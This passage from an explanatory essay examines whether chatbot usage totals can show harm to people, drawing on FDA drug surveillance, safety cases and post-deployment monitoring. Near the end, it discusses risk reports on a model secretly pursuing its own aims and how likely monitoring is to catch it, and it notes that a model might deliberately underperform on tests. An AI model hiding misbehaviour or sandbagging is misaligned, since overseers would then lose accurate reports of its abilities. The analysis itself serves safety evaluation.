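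Clio also analyses only conversations, so it can't directly observe what people do next or how this affects society. Analysing more conversations wouldn't remove this limitation, which is the most serious one for a claim about harm because both risks in the formula concern what happens outside the chat.

Clio's results may also not hold for other companies' models. Clio can't find rare behaviour, which matters little for a harm spread across many people, like bad health advice, but a great deal for biological weapons, where one user could cause nearly all the harm.

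Clio also cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Tamkin and colleagues treat its output as leads to check before basing decisions on them. They recommend combining it with user surveys, qualitative research and studies of real-world impact.

### How drug regulators separate reports from risk

Drug regulators have a similar problem. Millions of people take a medicine, some of them become ill, and the regulator has to work out whether the medicine was responsible.

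The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of suspected side effects in a database called FAERS. The database is becoming part of a larger system launched in March 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FAERS 2026* (2026). The FDA warns that a report doesn't prove the drug caused the problem. Many problems go unreported, and publicity can affect how many reports arrive. The agency therefore says nobody can use the database to calculate how often a side effect occurs. Threat reports and databases of AI incidents have much the same weaknesses.

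To turn reports into a rate, a regulator also needs to know how many people take the drug. An FDA presentation notes that this number can only be projected from data on drug use. Similarly, a chatbot's usage totals help to show how many people used it, but not what happened to them.

In July 2023, the FDA began investigating reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour among people taking GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. An early review of clinical trials found no link, but each trial had too few cases to settle the question.

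The FDA (2026) then combined data from 91 trials involving 107,910 patients, some of whom had received a placebo. It also studied insurance records for 2,243,138 people with type 2 diabetes. About half had started a GLP-1 drug and the rest an SGLT-2 inhibitor, another type of diabetes drug. Neither analysis found an increased risk. In January 2026, the agency asked for the suicide warning to be removed from three weight-loss drugs.

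Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* reports, from the insurance records, 1.13 cases of intentional self-harm per 1,000 person-years among people taking GLP-1 drugs (a person-year is one person followed for one year). The rate was 1.22 among people taking SGLT-2 inhibitors, so the GLP-1 drugs were probably not the reason for the cases. Without that comparison, the total could look alarming, because a million people taking GLP-1 drugs for a year would have about 1,130 cases.

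Even this study does not rule out an 8% increase in risk with GLP-1 drugs. The estimated risk was 0.93 times that with SGLT-2 inhibitors, with a 95% range of 0.81 to 1.08. At a rate of 1.22 cases per 1,000 people a year, an 8% increase would mean about 1,000 extra cases a year among 10 million people. A chatbot with a billion users could likewise do considerable harm through an increase in risk too small for most studies to detect.

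Like the 1,130 cases on their own, OpenAI's 0.15% has no comparison group. A fair one would be hard to find, because people who discuss suicide with a chatbot were probably already in more distress than other people. The diabetes study reduced this kind of problem by comparing people who took different drugs for the same disease. A chatbot study could likewise compare people in similar distress who used different models.

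### A fragment of a safety case

A safety case has to explain how its evidence supports its claim. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise an AI safety case for going straight from the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack to the evidence, with no argument connecting the two. It would be easy to make the same mistake by citing usage totals for a claim about population-level risk without explaining how they support it.

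Here is an invented fragment for the chest-pain example, with the argument included.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chatbot causes no more than 100 extra delays in urgent treatment a year |
| Setting | The company's own consumer chatbot, with the current model |
| Evidence | In a random sample of 30,000 chest-pain conversations, a classifier found no reply that wrongly discouraged urgent treatment |
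| Argument | Finding none in 30,000 suggests a rate below 1 in 10,000, so at most about 100 of the million people who asked received such a reply. Nobody else delayed because of the chatbot |

This is much better evidence than most published totals. To include this many conversations about chest pain, an ordinary random sample would need to draw 30 million conversations from a billion. Several objections could still defeat the claim.

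| Objection | What would answer it |
|---|---|
| The classifier misses half of the bad replies, so the limit should be 200 | A test on real replies that doctors have judged |
| Some people describe a heart attack as indigestion, so their conversations never entered the sample | A search based on symptoms instead of the words "chest pain" |
| The company has updated the model since the sample | A new sample after each update |
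| People lose time typing to a chatbot before they call an ambulance, even if its advice is good | Hospital records for users and similar non-users |

The objection about lost time is the most damaging, because it contradicts the argument's last sentence and the provider can't answer it by reading more conversations. If 1% of the million people waited dangerously long while they typed, that would be 10,000 delays, compared with the 100 in the claim.

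The provider could instead make the narrower claim that no more than about 100 people a year receive a reply wrongly discouraging urgent treatment. The same evidence would support this well once the provider had tested its classifier and its search. But this claim is about the model's replies, and a regulator would still have to decide what it implies about patients.

Feakins and colleagues also argue that safety cases for AI focus too much on release. In established industries, engineers start the safety case during development and keep updating it until they retire the system. An aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only part of the argument that it is safe. Similarly, a year of reassuring usage totals is stronger evidence when combined with a good explanation of why the model should give safe advice.

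### What totals can do

Totals can still disprove a claim that something never happens. If a company says its chatbot never encourages self-harm, one confirmed conversation in which it did so refutes the claim, whatever the sample size.

Totals can also put an upper limit on how many users could be harmed. If only 200 people a year ask a chatbot how to fast for a month, no more than 200 users can come to harm by following its answers. This holds whatever the two risks in the formula are, provided the count includes everyone who asked. For the million people with chest pain, the same reasoning gives a limit of a million, which is too high to be useful. The reasoning also fails for misuse, because one user could harm thousands of other people.

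An unusual total can be a good reason to investigate. If questions about fasting suddenly rose from 200 to 20,000, a provider could check the model's answers, and doctors could look for related illnesses. They might find that people were only curious and hardly anyone was fasting.

A total can also show a change after the launch of a new model, if the provider uses the same classifier before and after. OpenAI has tried to predict such changes before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, its researchers took recent conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one. They counted the bad replies to make their predictions, then checked these against real conversations after the release.

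This is a demanding test because a wrong prediction would show up within weeks. The test would be stronger if the predictions were published beforehand in system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, as the researchers suggest. But the method predicts how often the model misbehaves, not what happens to users. It also generates only the next reply, so it can't show how a person would have responded or how the conversation would have continued.

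Outsiders may be able to run a version of this test. In a separate study, OpenAI had five of its models write new replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of bad behaviour in those replies with its best estimates from real use. A researcher without access to ChatGPT's records could generate the replies and measure the rates, but couldn't compare them with rates from real use.

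A provider cannot conclude from usage totals alone that harm is low. A low count of bad conversations could mean that few people were harmed, but those few may have been harmed severely, or the harm may have come from conversations that looked fine.

### Usage data in companies' risk reports

Some companies cite usage as evidence in their assessments of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* examined whether the company's model Claude Opus 4 might cause serious harm by pursuing aims of its own. The evidence included monitoring data, tests of the model and experience with similar models.

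Anthropic concluded that this evidence was strongly reassuring about harms that would require the model to work reliably for a long time without detection, but less reassuring about harms that could result from a single action. This distinction is sensible because there are many chances to detect a long campaign through monitoring, but only one to detect a single action.

Usage evidence also appears in later assessments. An April 2026 assessment (Anthropic, 2026) lists "deployment and usage patterns" among its background evidence, and Anthropic's February report covers automatic monitoring of how its staff use Claude Code.

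*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a critique of an Anthropic risk report, objects to the reasoning behind the report's low rating. The critique summarises that reasoning as "absence of evidence is evidence of absence".

Finding no problem can be good evidence that none exists, but only if monitoring would probably have found one. Suppose an analyst thinks, before looking at any data, that there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly misbehaving. Finding nothing lowers that chance to about 0.6% if monitoring would catch the misbehaviour 95% of the time, but only to about 7% if monitoring would catch it 30% of the time. A risk report that relies on finding nothing should therefore estimate how often its monitoring would have caught a problem.

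That estimate is hardest to make for the behaviour that matters most here. For example, a model that deliberately does badly on a test may look like one that lacks the ability.

### What could supply the missing numbers

Surveys, trials, medical records and gradual launches could each supply some of what usage data lack.

Surveys can show what people did after a conversation and what they would have done without it. For example, a provider could follow up a week later with people who reported chest pain and ask whether they went to hospital. But people may misremember, and those who had a heart attack may be less able to reply.

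Trials give the best evidence about cause, because researchers randomly assign who uses the chatbot. OpenAI and MIT's trial of emotional use, for instance, suggested that voice mode wasn't the main reason voice users seemed more attached. But rare harms are hard to detect in trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in self-harm from 1.2 to 1.3 cases per 1,000 people a year, researchers would need to follow about two million people in each group for a year.

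Medical records can cover that many people. According to the FDA's *Understanding CDER's Postmarket Safety Surveillance Programs and Public Data*, the agency's Sentinel System uses data on the medicines and diagnoses of more than 300 million people in the United States. Such records show who took a GLP-1 drug, but a researcher would have to link them to the chatbot provider's records to find out who asked about chest pain.

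Linking conflicts directly with the privacy protections on published usage data. Anthropic tests its releases against three criteria from draft European guidelines on anonymous data:

- no combination of details is unique to one person
- nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere
- the data support no specific, meaningful conclusion about an individual

Data that meet the second criterion can't be linked to hospital records, because the criterion exists to prevent such links. Researchers would have to link usage data to hospital records before producing totals, inside a closed system like the one OpenAI used to relate ChatGPT use to people's jobs. The results could be anonymous, but the system would hold people's private conversations alongside their medical histories, so a leak would be worse than a leak of either alone.

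Researchers could instead ask people for consent to use both their chats and their medical records, but those who agree are unlikely to be typical.

A gradual launch lets a provider estimate a feature's effect without linking individual records. Suppose a provider introduces a health feature in one region in March and in a similar region in September. In the six months before March, each region has 50 late hospital arrivals for heart attacks per 100,000 residents. In the next six months, the number rises to 53 in the region with the feature and 52 in the one without. The second region's rise suggests that the number would have risen by two without the feature, so the feature may have added one late arrival per 100,000 residents.

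Usage totals are much more useful in a study like this. If they show that 10% of residents used the feature, one extra late arrival per 100,000 residents means about ten per 100,000 users. Two regions would be too few to rule out chance, and the rise might have another cause, such as a hospital closure. The result would be much more convincing with 50 regions and randomly chosen launch dates, and researchers would not need to know which patients had used the chatbot.

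### Who should be able to study the data

Providers and outside researchers agree that evidence from real use is valuable, but differ over what it can support and who should control it.

Tamkin and colleagues present Clio as a platform for "empirically grounded AI safety and governance". That description is fair insofar as Clio replaces guesses about how people use Claude with observations. But safety and governance also depend on how that use affects people, which the paper says Clio can't observe.

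Nicholas, writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, made the case for outside access four months before Anthropic published Clio. He argued that lawmakers were trying to regulate AI without knowing which of its possible harms were actually occurring. He proposed three ways to fill the gap, each with a weakness:

| Proposal | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Users donate their chat histories | Donors may not be typical users |
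| Companies publish statistics on high-risk uses, such as health care | Companies may choose methods and figures that suit them |
| Researchers get direct access to conversations | Serious risks to users' privacy |

One of his examples shows why usage statistics would not be enough. Parents and teachers feared that ChatGPT would cause a surge in cheating at school, but early research found that high school students were cheating no more than before. Chat records alone couldn't have shown this. They might have contained millions of requests for homework help, which would have looked like proof of the surge. A comparison with how much students had cheated before ChatGPT settled the matter, at least provisionally.

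In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) propose using data that comes closer to what the formula requires. They want governments to connect data on where companies use AI, how people use it, and what harms and other effects follow. For example, a government could compare economic outcomes between regions that use AI more and regions that use it less.

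Connecting the data would not by itself show what caused what. Regions that adopt AI early may already be richer, so their incomes might have grown faster even without it. Stein and colleagues are right that governments need all three kinds of data, but governments would also need something like a gradual launch to separate the effects of AI from existing differences between regions.

They also warn that reporting rules can backfire. If a government requires companies to report how many accounts they close for misuse, a company that looks less hard for misuse will report fewer closures and look better. If reporting is voluntary, the companies that volunteer may not be typical.

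Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists connecting usage with real-world effects as an unsolved problem. They note that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and a US government risk-management profile both call for monitoring after release. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU rules don't specify how to analyse the results. The EU requires providers to report some serious incidents, but those reports go to different authorities, and nobody is required to combine or publish them.

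Anthropic says that "real oversight needs external researchers", and its 2026 pilot was a step in that direction. But the outside groups received only totals, so they could not find out what happened to users afterwards.

Giving more researchers the same totals would reduce a provider's control over which questions get answered, but the researchers still wouldn't have either of the risks in the formula. The records that could help estimate those risks, such as hospital admissions, fraud reports and school results, mostly belong to public bodies, insurers and banks. A provider can't compel those organisations to cooperate, and outside researchers can't compel the provider. Governments could require both to cooperate, which supports giving them the larger role that Stein and colleagues want.
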